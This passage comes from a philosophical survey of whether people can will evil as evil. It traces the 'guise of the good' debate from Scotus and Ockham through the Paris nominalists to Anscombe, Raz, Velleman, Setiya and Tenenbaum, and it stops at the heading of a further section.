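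Scotus does not claim that people can will against happiness. According to Koszkało, he finds it hard to understand how they could, since a person wills against a thing because of something bad in it, and perfect happiness has nothing bad in it. But a person can still not will happiness, and so can be free even towards a good that they can find no reason to reject.

### A sin from full freedom

Like Aquinas, Scotus distinguishes sins of passion, ignorance and malice. He holds that a sin of malice comes from the person's own freedom, when neither pleasure nor error leads him to it. This view appears in the second book of the *Ordinatio*. Soliani cites the passage from distinction 44, while the Jesuit theologian Juan de Salas discussed Scotus's view under distinction 43 in 1607.

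Scotus then says that a sin of malice is possible even if no created will can want evil as evil. It occurs when the will sins freely, without passion in the sensory appetite or error in reason. For Scotus, this is sin in its fullest form, because nothing apart from the will leads the person to choose a bad act.

Aquinas's malicious person knows that his act is wrong, but mistakenly thinks that what he gains is worth it. Scotus's malicious person doesn't make even this mistake. If Scotus is right, the error thesis is false, and so is the accompanying-error claim, at least on the most natural reading of "without error". We could perhaps reconcile him with the masters' proposition by saying that the choice causes the error afterwards, but his account of malice doesn't depend on this addition.

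The ambitious man seems to be a good example of malice. He is calm, he knows the facts, and we can suppose that he doesn't think the job is worth a slander. But Scotus says that nothing outside the will draws the malicious person towards evil, and the job attracts the ambitious man. Scotus could answer that this attraction comes from the will's own inclination towards advantage and isn't a passion of the senses. But if he meant that malice involves no attraction at all, then the ambitious man isn't malicious, and it is hard to think of anyone who is, except perhaps the man who tells the story because it is wrong.

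### Whether Scotus thought anyone can will evil as evil

Scotus's readers have disagreed for centuries about whether he thought people can will evil as evil. Salas thought he was undecided in the first book of the *Ordinatio* but found it probable in the second. William Chalmers, a Scottish theologian writing in 1630, reported a view that Scotus had taught it in the first two books and withdrawn it in the fourth. Among modern scholars, Walter Hoeres and Giovanni Pizzo hold that Scotus never accepted the possibility. Soliani thinks Scotus believed the axiom to be true but held that nobody had adequately proved it.

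The main evidence is a remark in the first book. Scotus says there that nobody has proved that the will cannot reject a good in which it finds nothing bad, or that it cannot will something in which it finds nothing good. But he is criticising other people's arguments, and he may still accept their conclusion.

The passage on malice is similar. Scotus says that malice would be easy to distinguish from other sins if people could will evil as evil, and then explains how to distinguish it if they cannot. He wouldn't need the second explanation if he were sure that they can. Together with his view that good is the object of willing, this makes Soliani's reading the most plausible. It also explains why later writers could claim Scotus for either side. William of Ockham, a younger Franciscan, later denied the axiom outright.

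It matters little to the argument about the error thesis which reading is correct. Scotus's case against the thesis relies on the will's freedom to act without passion or error, and he says explicitly that this doesn't require anyone to want evil as evil.

### Whether a free choice is a matter of chance

Suppose we fix everything about the ambitious man up to the moment he speaks, including his character, his feelings and his opinion of what he is about to do. According to Scotus, he could still either speak or keep silent. But then, if he speaks, nothing about him explains why he did so. His slander begins to look like a matter of chance, and so not something we can blame him for.

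Scotus answers in his questions on Aristotle's *Metaphysics* by distinguishing two ways a thing can be undetermined. Matter is undetermined because it lacks something, as soft wax has no particular shape until someone presses it into one. The will is undetermined because it has more than enough power for either act, so it can settle on one without help from anything else. Article 135 treated the will as undetermined in the first way, and Scotus thinks this is the mistake behind the objection. If someone asks why the will chose this act and not the other, Scotus says the only answer is that the will is the will, just as heat heats because it is heat. He adds that people know from experience they have this power, because a person who chooses is aware that he could have chosen differently.

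The comparison with heat is not very convincing. Heat always heats, so its nature explains what it does. But the ambitious man's will could equally have produced silence, and "because it is the will" would have explained that just as well. The appeal to experience is also weak, since a person may feel that he could have done otherwise only because he doesn't know what moved him.

Scotus has a better reply in his account of the two inclinations. Unlike a coin, the ambitious man has an aim, since he slanders his colleague to get her job. If he had kept silent, he would have done so because slander is unjust. He had a reason for either course, so what he did was neither against all his reasons nor an accident. The account leaves unexplained only why he acted on one reason rather than the other.

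Some people will think this still leaves too much unexplained. If we replayed the same moment a hundred times and the man spoke in sixty of the replays, it would be hard to say what he did differently in the other forty to deserve any credit. Scotus would reply that the man controlled the outcome every time, because each time he was the one who chose. Whether such control is enough for blame depends on whether a person can be responsible for a difference that nothing about him explains.

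The reply doesn't help if malice involves no attraction. If neither the job nor anything else attracts the man, he has no reason to speak, and his speaking would be almost random. So Scotus can answer the objection only if his malicious person wants something, most obviously some good.

Intellectualists don't do much better, because they cannot say why only one of Augustine's two men misjudged. Hoffmann finds that Bonaventure, Aquinas and Scotus all trace evil to the will and treat it as ultimately unexplainable.

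## Willing evil because it is evil: Ockham and his successors

William of Ockham (about 1287–1347), an English Franciscan, went further than Scotus by saying that people can want evil as evil. Scotus had argued that people can do wrong without passion or error, whether or not they can want evil in this way. Ockham also noticed that the axiom is impossible to deny on one reading, but only because it then has almost no content.

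### Two senses of "good"

Ockham discusses this in the eighth of his *Quaestiones variae*, a collection of disputed questions. He says that "good" in one sense covers the honourable, the useful and the pleasant, a division he takes from Aristotle. In another sense it means whatever someone wants or could want. "Bad" has two corresponding senses.

Ockham accepts the axiom if "good" means whatever someone could want, since nobody can want what can't be wanted. Braekman, in *Ockham et la possibilité de vouloir le mal sub ratione mali*, compares this with saying that the eye can see only what is visible. Read this way, the axiom is true, but it doesn't tell us which things people can want. Even the perverse man with the rumour would fit it. He wanted to do wrong, so doing wrong was "good" in this sense. A defender who insists that the man must have seen something in doing wrong, or he wouldn't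 have done it, may be saying only that he wanted to do it. Modern critics of the axiom make a similar complaint.

Ockham denies the axiom if "good" means honourable, useful or pleasant. He says that a person can will something bad that is "neither really nor apparently good", and can reject something good that is neither really nor apparently bad. A thing is apparently bad if the person's own intellect judges it to be bad, and it is also really bad if that judgement is correct.

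Ockham's view depends on a strong idea of freedom, which he defines as "the power I have to produce various effects, indifferently and in a contingent manner" (translated in Fedriga and Michałowska 2022, *Safeguarding Free Will*). Like Scotus, he means that a person could act or not act in exactly the same conditions, whatever his intellect judges he should do. According to Braekman, Ockham thinks people can want anything they can conceive of, so long as it isn't impossible.

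### The argument from idolatry

Ockham argues for his denial with the example of worshipping other gods. The argument concerns sins of commission, which consist in doing something forbidden, not in failing to do something required. Braekman quotes the Latin text, and its steps are roughly these:

1. Suppose a man's reason correctly judges that worshipping other gods is bad. Then it is bad both really and apparently.
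2. Either he can will to worship them while judging this, or he can't.
3. If he can, then he can will something that is really and apparently bad, and in no way good in the first sense.
4. If he can't, then he can never commit this sin, because a sin of commission consists in willing the opposite of what right reason says.
5. Under the laws God has laid down, people in this life can earn merit over something only if they could also incur blame over it. So if the man can't commit idolatry, he deserves no credit for refusing to.
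6. But people can sin by idolatry, and they can deserve credit for refusing it.
7. So he can will to worship other gods while judging that it is bad, and the conclusion in step 3 follows.

Ockham uses the same reasoning to show that people can reject what they judge to be good. If someone can earn merit by willing a good thing, he must be able to incur blame by rejecting it.

Peter John Olivi, an earlier Franciscan whom Soliani quotes, had already held that nobody could earn merit without the power to sin. Henry Harclay, who probably taught Ockham, wrote that the will would earn no merit if it necessarily followed reason.

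### What the argument leaves out

The argument has a gap at step 3. We have supposed that the man judges idolatry to be bad, so he doesn't think it honourable. But he may still think it useful or pleasant. A Christian in ancient Rome might burn incense to the emperor because soldiers would otherwise kill him. He judges this to be a sin, does it anyway, and on Ockham's view deserves blame. Yet he sees it as useful because it keeps him alive. So people could commit idolatry, and deserve blame for it, even if nobody ever willed anything without seeing some good in it.

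Braekman avoids this problem by taking "good" in the argument to mean only the honourable, the one kind of the three that is morally good. On his reading, to will evil as evil is just to will an act knowing that it is forbidden. He says Ockham obviously doesn't deny that a sinner may find his act pleasant.

Braekman's reading makes the argument more plausible, but it also means that Ockham isn't rejecting the axiom, which was never about moral goodness alone. The ambitious man, who knows that slander is wrong, would count as willing evil as evil on this reading, though the axiom applies to him without difficulty. The reading also fits the text imperfectly, because Braekman adds the Latin word for "honourable" in brackets after Ockham's phrase "in no way good", while Ockham's words refer to the whole division, including the useful and the pleasant.

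A supporter of Ockham could try to close the gap with a different example. Suppose a man sees nothing useful or pleasant in worshipping other gods. If he can't will it, then by step 5 he deserves no credit for refusing. Ockham would find this absurd, because he says that people can earn merit or blame over any object.

But it isn't clearly absurd. A person who has never wanted to eat gravel deserves no credit for not eating it. Some people will reply that a person so good that cruelty has no appeal for him does deserve praise. If they are right, then people can deserve praise for refusing what they could not have willed, and step 5 is false. Either way, we don't have to accept that the man could will an act in which he saw no good.

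Ockham also defends such a power by appealing to experience. He admits that nobody can prove in advance that the will is free but, like Scotus, he points out that we can refuse to do something however firmly reason tells us to do it. Experience suggests that people can act against their judgement, as weak-willed people do. It is much less clear that anyone has experienced willing something without finding anything attractive in it.

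### Whether the sinner's reason is mistaken

The argument is a greater threat to the error thesis. If a man sins by willing contrary to right reason, his judgement is correct, so no mistaken judgement can explain the sin.

Aquinas would question step 4, because he thinks even a malicious person mistakenly judges the gain to be worth the wrong, and he doesn't excuse the mistake. On his view, people could deserve blame even if they never acted against a fully correct judgement.

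Ockham is more willing to let ignorance excuse people. According to Braekman, Ockham distinguishes avoidable mistakes from unavoidable ones. Someone who has taken proper care and still gets it wrong is innocent. He acts virtuously if he follows his mistaken judgement, and sins if he goes against it. So if the man with the rumour has checked carefully and sincerely believes he ought to report his colleague, he would do wrong by keeping silent, even though his silence would spare an innocent woman.

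An avoidable mistake is different because it results from an earlier choice not to find out the truth. Braekman concludes that, for Ockham, every sin of ignorance begins as a sin of malice. This reverses the error thesis, since a wrong choice explains the blameworthy error.

Some blameworthy ignorance may not come from an earlier choice to do what one knew was wrong. A man who avoids checking the client accounts because he hopes the rumour is true has made such a choice, but a careless man may never have thought of checking them. The careless man could still be at fault, though it is hard to find an earlier moment at which he knowingly did wrong. Ockham's account of ignorance therefore shows how some errors can come from a bad will, but not that all blameworthy errors do.

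### Doing wrong to test one's freedom

Some of Ockham's contemporaries discussed a more specific example of someone who wants to do wrong in order to find out whether he is free to do it.

Richard Kilvington (about 1302–1361) was one of the Oxford Calculators, a group known for their work in logic and mathematical physics. In his questions on Aristotle's *Ethics*, which Fedriga and Michałowska date to 1324–1325, he imagines a man who has the virtue of generosity but could deliberately squander money in public or act like a miser in private. According to Soliani, Kilvington says the man might do this to avoid other people's judgement, to test the freedom of his will, or to make his inner act better by going to excess or falling short.

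Soliani thinks that Kilvington wasn't really rejecting the axiom, because in each case the man has some aim other than evil itself. This seems right, since a generous man who acts as a miser does so to protect his reputation.

Kilvington also discusses a choice between two equally attractive options. He says the will then commits itself to one of them. An opponent might object that it would first have to commit itself to making that commitment, and so on without end. Kilvington answers that the will does both in a single act. Even if he is right, this doesn't help someone who wants to reject the axiom, because a person facing such a choice sees something good in both options, just like the person choosing fruit for breakfast.

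Robert Holcot (about 1290–1349), a Dominican, reported a more extreme use of the idea but did not accept it. He said that some "moderns" held that a person could will his own misery and eternal damnation if he set out to test his freedom. Their opponents objected that people can want only what seems pleasant, useful or honourable. The moderns replied that these are the only kinds of good for a well-ordered will, but that for a disordered will a thing becomes good just because the person wants it.

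That reply leaves nothing to dispute. If damnation is good because someone wants it, then "good" is meant in Ockham's second sense, and nobody needs to deny that people always want what is good in that sense.

Adam Wodeham (about 1295–1358), another English Franciscan, treats the wish to test one's freedom as an ordinary reason. He says that a person who could have something in a better or a worse way, with everything else equal, can't choose the worse way without some "why". The person might have such a reason if the better way had something unpleasant attached to it, or if he wanted to test his freedom.

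Marsilius of Inghen, who died in 1396, uses this to defend the axiom. He grants that the wrongness of a sin has nothing good in it, and that a person can still will that wrongness. But he thinks that the person then finds something good in it for himself. The person may want to test his freedom, in which case freedom is the good he seeks, or he may want to be famous for his crimes, since people remember extreme sinners.

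Suppose the man with the rumour tells it to find out whether he can do what he knows to be wrong. The ambitious man would be happy to get the job honestly, but an innocent act would be useless to this man because it wouldn't test anything. So he does want to tell the story because it is wrong. The axiom allows this, because he wants the wrongness as a means, as the surgeon wants to remove a leg, and the good he hopes to gain is proof that he is free.

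He also can't use the test to show that the axiom is false, because he would have to will something in which he saw no good at all. Once he decides to try, he sees some good in the act, since it would be useful to him as evidence.

Soliani goes further and concludes that nobody can will evil as evil, because anyone who seems to do so is really trying to exalt his own freedom. This doesn't follow. Marsilius explains the behaviour of people who want to test their freedom, but Ockham doesn't mention that motive in his argument from idolatry, and the perverse man may not have it. We could rule him out only if we knew that everyone who appears to will evil as evil has some such aim.

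### Mair and de Hangest

In the early sixteenth century, several teachers at the University of Paris took up these ideas. The best known, the Scottish theologian John Mair (about 1467–1550), was cautious about them. In a commentary printed in 1516, he first presents the usual view that nobody can reject happiness in general, and supports it with Dionysius's saying that no one acts intending what is bad. He then says that someone could "not improbably" hold instead that a person can reject happiness and will evil to test his freedom.

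Mair answers Dionysius that no one acts with only badness in view, and that this person has another motive, to test his freedom. This is surprising because Marsilius says almost exactly the same thing in defence of the axiom. Mair is describing a person who wills evil for the sake of something else.

Mair seems bolder in his 1530 commentary on Aristotle's *Ethics*. Lagerlund (2020), in *Willing Evil*, says Mair appears to hold there that people can will evil for its own sake. In the passage Soliani quotes, Mair says that the will can want something bad in which it has been shown no good. But he explains this by imagining that Socrates thinks of a bad thing without noticing whether it is good or bad. If Socrates wants it, he is a counterexample to the axiom, since he sees no good in it. Even then, he doesn't want it *because* it is bad, since he hasn't noticed that it is. The only reason Mair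 gives for thinking anyone could want a thing in this way is the fullness of the will's freedom.

Mair doesn't think the intellect has the same freedom. Kärkkäinen (2015), in *Conscience and Synderesis in John Mair's Philosophical Theology*, explains that, for Mair, anyone who understands a basic moral principle accepts it at once. One such principle is that nobody should do anything disgraceful. A wrongdoer therefore can't decide not to believe the principle, although he can refuse to act on it.

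Jérôme de Hangest, a French theologian who taught in Paris at the same time, stated the view more strongly. He held that a person can want evil as evil, reject good as good, and want things they see as neither. He thought the intellect has to show the will what there is to choose, but he compared the intellect to a servant guiding his mistress, who gives the orders.

One of de Hangest's arguments is that people can want whatever they can think about. The intellect can consider anything that exists, good or bad, and he assumes that the will has the same range. Domingo de Soto, a Spanish Dominican who opposed the Paris view, argues that people can't want a thing unless it seems good to them, just as they can't assent to a statement unless it seems true.

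Soto's comparison reveals a weakness in de Hangest's argument. People can think about false statements without being able to believe them, so perhaps they can also think about bad things without being able to want them. But Soto hasn't proved that wanting is like believing, and Scotus would have said it isn't, because the will is free and the intellect is not.

De Hangest dealt with authorities such as Augustine and Dionysius by saying that the axiom is true "as a rule". Theologians distinguished what God does within the order he has established from what he could do by his absolute power, and Harclay had already applied this distinction to the human will. De Hangest said that people ordinarily will what seems good to them, but that by the will's absolute power a person can break this rule if he wants to use his freedom to the full.

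This turns the axiom from a necessary truth into a generalisation about human behaviour. It would still make sense to look for a motive when we hear of a murder, as Augustine says people do, because there nearly always is one. But if we found none, we couldn't conclude from the axiom alone that we had missed one.

### The bull of Phalaris

Philip Melanchthon (1497–1560), a German Protestant reformer and colleague of Luther, called the Paris view a dream. In a commentary on the soul printed in 1540, he says people have some freedom, but their wills are made to want the good. Otherwise, he argues, there would be no more cause for the will to rest in God than in the bull of Phalaris, the hollow bronze bull in which a tyrant of ancient Sicily was said to have roasted his victims alive.

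Melanchthon argues that some things are worth having as final goals and others are not, and that this difference should help explain what people want. If someone could adopt being roasted alive as a final goal as easily as perfect happiness, the goodness of happiness would seem to have nothing to do with why anyone wants it.

Ockham and his followers could give a partial answer. They don't deny that God is better than the bull, or that people can see by reason that they should prefer him. A person who loves God can do so because God is good, even if he was free to refuse, since a reason can explain an act without forcing it. De Hangest can add that people regularly want what seems good.

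They have much less to say about the man who chooses the bull. If he finds nothing honourable, useful or pleasant in it, and isn't trying to prove anything, they can say that he was free to choose it, but not what he was seeking. This leaves Ockham with the same difficulty about chance and blame that Scotus faced if malice involves no attraction, though it doesn't prove that nobody could make such a choice.

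### A small minority

Lagerlund says that "very few thinkers" in the history of philosophy have held that people can will evil for the sake of evil, and that Ockham is the most famous medieval one. Soliani describes those who rejected the axiom as a minority even among voluntarists. He finds similar views in some Paris disputations attributed to Scotus, though their authorship is uncertain. He also adds Gervasius Wain, a follower of Ockham, to the Paris group. William Chalmers claimed in 1630 that all the nominalists (the school associated with Ockham) had followed Ockham on this, but Marsilius, who is usually counted as one of them, did not.

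In the seventeenth century, the main supporters were Franciscans who used Ockham to interpret Scotus. Filippo Fabri thought that people always want what is good for themselves, but that they can also want something bad for its own sake. His example was a person so wicked that he wants God not to exist, although he would gain no good or pleasure from it. This is a better example than the man who tests his freedom, because the wicked man isn't using evil as a means to anything. But Fabri doesn't show that the wicked man sees no good in a world without God. The man might hate God and think God deserves not to exist.

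Juan Iribarne y Uraburu, a Franciscan writing in 1643, rejected Scotus's comparison of willing evil as evil to seeing a sound. He argued that nobody ever sees a sound, but people accept what they know to be evil whenever they sin. But he again moved from knowing that an act is evil to wanting it because it is evil.

None of these writers gives an example of someone who clearly wants evil and sees no good in it. But they show that the axiom isn't obvious once "good" means more than "wanted", so its defenders need an argument for it. Mair thought they didn't have one. He called the opposite view "not improbable" because, although most people rejected it, nobody could prove it wrong.

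## Whether acting for a reason requires seeing some good in the act

Mair challenged defenders of the axiom to prove it. Most older arguments started from claims about what exists or what a will is, and drew conclusions about what people want. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe started from the answers people give when asked why they are doing something. Much of the modern case for the axiom grew out of this approach.

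### The saucer of mud

Anscombe holds that an act is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense that asks for the person's reason. A man who has knocked over a glass without noticing can only say that he didn't know he was doing it. A man who did it on purpose can usually say what it was for. We can build an argument for the axiom on this:

1. To act intentionally is to act for a reason.
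2. A person's reason makes the act intelligible to him, so that he sees a point in doing it.
3. Only something that seems good to him in some respect can do that.
4. So anyone who acts intentionally sees some good in what he does.

Anscombe's best-known example supports the third step. A man says he wants a saucer of mud. When someone asks what for, he says it isn't for anything; he just wants it. His listener will try to find out what is desirable about the mud. Perhaps it is a symbol, or he enjoys it, or he wants something to call his own. If he rejects every suggestion, it is hard to understand what he means by saying he wants it.

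According to Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations*, Anscombe thinks that once someone has given a "desirability characterisation" of what they want, asking "Why do you want it?" again is pointless or impossible. Tenenbaum's handbook chapter *The Guise of the Good* gives the example of someone pumping water. We would still want to know why if she said that she wanted the water to go a mile further south, but not if she said that children there have no clean water.

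Tenenbaum notes that the mud example might sound odd only because mud is a thing rather than an action, so he adds two examples of actions. Anscombe imagines someone who finds all the green books in his house and spreads them out on the roof for no particular reason. The American philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he doesn't want to hear music or anything else.

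These examples show that being disposed to do something is not the same as seeing a point in it. But they don't show that nobody could want the mud, because if a listener doesn't understand a man, that doesn't prove he wants nothing. They also leave open whether a point must always be something good.

Anscombe does avoid one way of making the axiom trivially true. In a passage that Bond quotes in *On Desiring the Desirable* (1981), she says that the good a person has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good", though the thing he wants need not really have it. So the man can't satisfy her by replying that the good of the mud is that he wants it, although that reply would be enough in the empty sense of "good" that Ockham identified.

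### Acts done for no reason

The first step of the argument looks false. People run a hand through their hair while talking, or scratch idly at a table. They do these things intentionally but usually for no reason. Raz (2008), in *On The Guise of the Good*, accepts that there is no reason in such cases and revises the thesis, though a defender could instead say that the reasons are too trivial to mention.

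Raz distinguishes two kinds of intention. An independent intention is one a person can have while he isn't carrying it out, such as an intention to fly to New York next week. An embedded intention is the way a person guides what he is doing, as when he sips from a glass while thinking about something else. The revised thesis covers only acts done with an independent intention. People do these acts for what they take to be reasons, and a reason is a fact that shows some value in the act. So, unless they are confused about what a reason is, they believe there is some good in what they do.

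This belief doesn't have to be in their minds at the time, and they don't have to use the word "good". Raz imagines a miner who votes against closing his pit and says he has no hope of saving it, "Just principles." The miner may deny that his vote does any good, but he thinks his principles require it, and Raz counts this as seeing value in the vote.

The thesis also has to allow for acts like that of Ignatius, who blows up an airliner to destroy incriminating documents, knowing that everyone on board will die. Raz says Ignatius kills the passengers intentionally, although he sees no reason to kill them and would be just as happy if the plane were empty. Ignatius does see a reason to destroy the documents, and he knows that destroying them this way will kill people. Similarly, the ambitious man with the rumour can ruin his colleague intentionally without seeing any good in her ruin.

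Raz argues that idle acts don't refute his view because they are less than fully intentional, since people hardly attend to them and don't mind if they go wrong. A man stroking his hair may flatten it without noticing, but nobody gives a party or writes a novel so inattentively. Raz also treats acts done under hypnosis or from kleptomania as exceptions, because the person's purpose is imposed on her from outside. He thinks that a theory of action should have exceptions, and that one without any has probably missed something.

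This is a fair way to deal with the hair example, since we can tell how much attention someone is paying without first deciding whether he sees any good in what he is doing. Raz's case of Jamie, who is much like Plato's Leontius, is harder to deal with. There has been a horrible accident outside Jamie's window. He knows the sight will make him feel ill, and he could stay away, but he goes to look. He says he has no reason to look. Raz replies that Jamie does see some value in relieving the urge, and perhaps in a pleasure he would rather not admit to.

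That may be true of many people who stare at accidents. But part of Raz's evidence is that Jamie decided to look, and this is evidence only if people always see some good in what they decide to do. Raz admits that this thesis is sometimes the main ground for saying that a person believes there is some good in an act. He compares this to inferring that a man thinks his brother is unmarried because he thinks his brother is a bachelor. He also admits that such inferences have to wait until the thesis is established, so Jamie's case can't help establish it.

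### Seeing the good and not wanting it

In 1979 the philosopher Michael Stocker complained that most philosophers thought "the good and only the good attracts". He pointed to people who are depressed, exhausted or disaffected. Such people may see as clearly as ever that it would be good to visit a friend or finish a piece of work, yet have no wish to do either.

Stocker's examples convincingly show that people don't always want what they see as good. They don't refute the axiom, which is that people want *only* what they see as good. A depressed man who stays in bed may still want something he sees as good, such as rest or avoiding the effort of talking to anyone.

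The examples count more strongly against Davidson's principle that a person who judges one thing better than another also wants it more. They are also a problem for philosophers who identify wanting something with perceiving it as good and who, according to Orsi's survey *The Guise of the Good*, hold that people want everything they perceive to be good. These philosophers can reply that the depressed man judges the visit to be good but it no longer looks good to him, just as someone can recognise that a joke is funny without being amused. This reply is plausible, but it means that judging something good is different from seeing it as good.

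### Whether wanting is a view about value

The American philosopher David Velleman wrote in 1992, "The agent portrayed in much philosophy of action is, let's face it, a square," because this agent does nothing intentionally unless he regards it as desirable. Raz answers that this view fits Hitler and religious fanatics, who are hardly bland, more easily than it fits the local grocer.

Velleman also disputes a common defence of the axiom, that wanting is related to the good as believing is related to the truth. He points out that people can treat a statement as true without believing it, as when they assume it for the sake of argument. A believer is also trying to get the truth right. Someone who wants a thing treats it as something to bring about, but Velleman thinks he need not be trying to get its value right. The desire requires only that the thing be attainable. A man can want a cigarette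 without having any view about whether smoking it would be good.

Attainability can't explain why wanting a saucer of mud is odd, because mud is easy to get. Velleman could answer that odd desires are still desires. If so, his argument counts against the axiom as a claim about desire, but not against Raz's version, which is only about intentions.

Velleman concedes that a person who acts for reasons must care about doing what is justified, or what makes sense, as Kirwin points out in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*. Velleman adds that in a mood such as despair it can make sense to do something bad. Kirwin thinks this concession keeps the spirit of the axiom. But it leaves out the link between making sense and being good, which the argument from "Why?" needs. If a man turns down an invitation because going out would not fit his mood, a defender of the argument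 has to find some good in fitting a mood. Perhaps it is a relief not to pretend. If the man denies even that, it is hard to see what good is left.

Velleman later proposed that people aim to understand themselves when they act. Tenenbaum asks in *The Guise of the Good* why a person shouldn't give up a little self-understanding for a lot of money. The same difficulty can't arise for the good, because the money would have to seem good too. Tenenbaum counts this as an advantage of the axiom, but it may be one only because "good" covers anything a person might give something up for.

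### The father who runs from the fire

The philosopher Kieran Setiya objects that people can act for a reason without thinking it a good one. *No Sympathy for the Devil* (Wright 2020) quotes his example of a man who runs out of a burning house and leaves his family inside. When someone tells him he should have gone upstairs to rescue them, he agrees. He says the danger is his reason for running away but doesn't justify it.

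Setiya's argument depends on the difference between explaining an act and justifying it. "He is running because the house is on fire" can be true even if the fire doesn't justify his running. The same goes for "I am running because the house is on fire." So someone can know what he is doing and why, which on Setiya's view is enough for acting intentionally, and still see no good in it.

Kirwin compares acting for a reason with believing something. People believe false things, but it doesn't follow that I can believe something while thinking it false. The comparison shows that what is true of other people's reasons may not be true of reasons I am acting on now, though Kirwin doesn't accuse Setiya of making that inference. Tenenbaum gives a similar reply.

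The comparison with belief supports this view less than it seems to. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd, but people often say "I shouldn't be doing this, but I am." A defender can answer, perhaps rightly, that someone who says this still sees *some* good in the act, but the comparison doesn't show that they do.

In another reply, Wright argues that if the father had deliberated first, he would have counted the danger as relevant to whether to run, and that only considerations for or against an act are relevant in deliberation. But if he had deliberated, he might have gone upstairs, so what he would have thought then doesn't show what he thought as he ran.

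A better reply is that the father does see some good in running, because it will save his life. He is ashamed, so he says the danger is no reason at all, when he probably means it is not nearly a good enough one. If he said that staying alive was worth nothing to him, and that he was running only to stay alive, he would be as puzzling as the man with the mud.

Raz adds that Setiya's account misses a difference between kinds of explanation. If Jill kills Jim, we might say she did it because she was jealous, because of a sudden rage, or to inherit his money. All of these could be true, but only the money, which she could weigh against other things, explains why she decided to do it and didn't resist the urge.

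Setiya also argues that the axiom fails to explain how people know what they are doing without watching themselves. A man can believe he has an excellent reason to get up and still stay in bed. This shows that seeing some good in an act is not sufficient for doing it intentionally, but the axiom is only that it is necessary.

### An extra step

The English philosopher Bernard Williams raised a simpler doubt in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He was attacking an argument that anyone who wants things must regard his own freedom as good, and so must respect other people's. Williams objected that going from wanting something to thinking it is good takes an "extra step". Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, finds three arguments for this in a short passage.

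One objection to the view that acting for a reason requires seeing some good in the act is that calling something good implies that other people could recognise it as good, however vaguely, and many people pursue personal aims without supposing this. Another is that what is good for a person, Williams thinks, involves his longer-term interests, and people have immediate wants that are not about those interests.

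The obvious answer is that an immediate want can be for something pleasant. Orsi replies that seeing even a brief pleasure as good for me means seeing it as making my life better. This seems too demanding, since a man who scratches an itch can welcome the relief without thinking about his life as a whole, and philosophers have counted pleasure as a good since Aristotle.

Orsi thinks the remaining argument is the hardest to answer. It concerns a monk who sees the spiritual life as the only thing of value in his life, but who also wants sex. If wanting something always involves seeing it as good, he must see some value in sex too, and the description of him is false. But it seems perfectly possible for someone to be like this.

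A defender could say that the monk judges only the spiritual life to be good, though sex still appears good to him. Orsi objects that if this appearance is an evaluation at all, the monk's evaluations conflict, so he doesn't find value only in the spiritual life. I'd put the defender's case more strongly than Orsi does. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who is certain it is straight, and his beliefs about its shape don't conflict.

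The monk's commitment likewise consists in what he judges. This answer works only if something appearing good to him involves more than his being drawn to it.

### Davidson on weakness of will

Weakness of will is a problem for anyone who thinks that intending to do something is judging it best. Davidson thought roughly this, but he also thought that people sometimes act against their better judgement. In 1970 he tried to reconcile the two by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. The weak man with the rumour might make both:

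- All things considered: given everything relevant that he knows, silence is better than speaking.
- Unconditional: speaking is better than silence.

These judgements don't contradict each other, because the all-things-considered judgement is only about which act the reasons support. Similarly, a person can accept that the clouds make rain likely and still conclude that it will stay dry. Davidson thinks that people act on their unconditional judgements. The weak man is irrational because he should have judged unconditionally that silence is better, and he didn't.

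Davidson thus agrees with common sense that people act against the conclusion they reach by weighing all their reasons, and with Socrates that nobody acts against their own unconditional judgement. The best-judgement claim therefore survives if it is restricted to unconditional judgements. The accompanying-error claim also survives for the weak-willed person, whose unconditional judgement is false.

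Tenenbaum reports in *The Guise of the Good* that several philosophers, including Michael Bratman and Christine Tappolet, think people can act against their unconditional judgements too. The weak man seems to be an example, since he might tell himself that silence is simply better and then speak. Davidson would have to say that this was not the man's real unconditional judgement. But if the only evidence for that is that the man spoke, Davidson is inferring the judgement from the act, and no act could count against the theory.

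### Appearing good and being judged good

Tenenbaum's own solution is that an act can appear good to someone who judges that it isn't. He discusses Gary Watson's example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player may judge that doing so has no value at all. Tenenbaum compares him to someone looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear unequal even to a person who has measured them.

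On this view, a desire is like an appearance and an intention is like a belief. A weak-willed person concludes that an act is good from an appearance he has already rejected, much as people sometimes keep trusting evidence they know to be unreliable. Tenenbaum adds that this conclusion need not be a belief. He prefers a version of the axiom on which intending to do something is itself a way of taking it to be good, just as believing something is a way of taking it to be true. The weak-willed man can therefore take speaking to be good, by intending to speak, while believing that silence is best.

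This fits the weak man better than Davidson's account does, but it faces a dilemma. If "seeing as good" only means being drawn to something, the axiom is just the claim that people are drawn to whatever they want. Nobody would deny that, and it is true even of the perverse man. If the phrase means judging something to be good, then Jamie looks like a counterexample, and so does the squash player if he strikes.

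An appearance of good is supposed to be something between an urge to act and a judgement that the act is good. Quinn's man with the radios feels drawn to turn them on. If this is enough for turning them on to appear good to him, then an appearance of good is just an urge. If it isn't enough, then people can be drawn to do things that don't appear good to them, and anyone who thinks intentional action requires an appearance of good has to explain why people can't also do those things intentionally.

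Tenenbaum could answer that taking something to be good is subject to a standard that a mere urge is not. A belief has gone wrong if it is false, and on his view an intention has gone wrong if the act isn't good. This gives the axiom some content. But Velleman and Setiya deny that intentions have to meet this standard, so appealing to it can't persuade them.

Raz argues that people can't weigh and count reasons without some idea of value. In his first example, if Jill learned that she would never sleep again after killing for the money, she would hesitate, even if she went ahead. In another, Brian beats up a stranger for being a foreigner and can't say why that is a reason, but he still treats it as one because he can weigh it against other considerations. Counting reasons also depends on value. An act that saves both a life and a beautiful painting has two reasons in its favour because it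 does two kinds of good.

Weighing is more than being drawn to something, and people can do it without stating a judgement about the good. But it isn't a perfect test of whether someone sees good in an act. An addict who hates his drug may put off a dose because the police are nearby. He is weighing his craving against the risk of arrest, yet he may insist that there is nothing good about taking the drug. He may be overlooking the relief it gives him, but someone would have to show that he is.

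Raz's revised thesis therefore comes closest to escaping the dilemma. It makes a substantial claim about acts that people set out to do, and it explains why the mud and the green books are so baffling. To do this, it has to allow exceptions, and Raz even accepts that people can choose an act because it is bad. That makes it more like de Hangest's rule about what people ordinarily want than like the strict axiom, which rules such people out.

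### From the axiom to the error thesis

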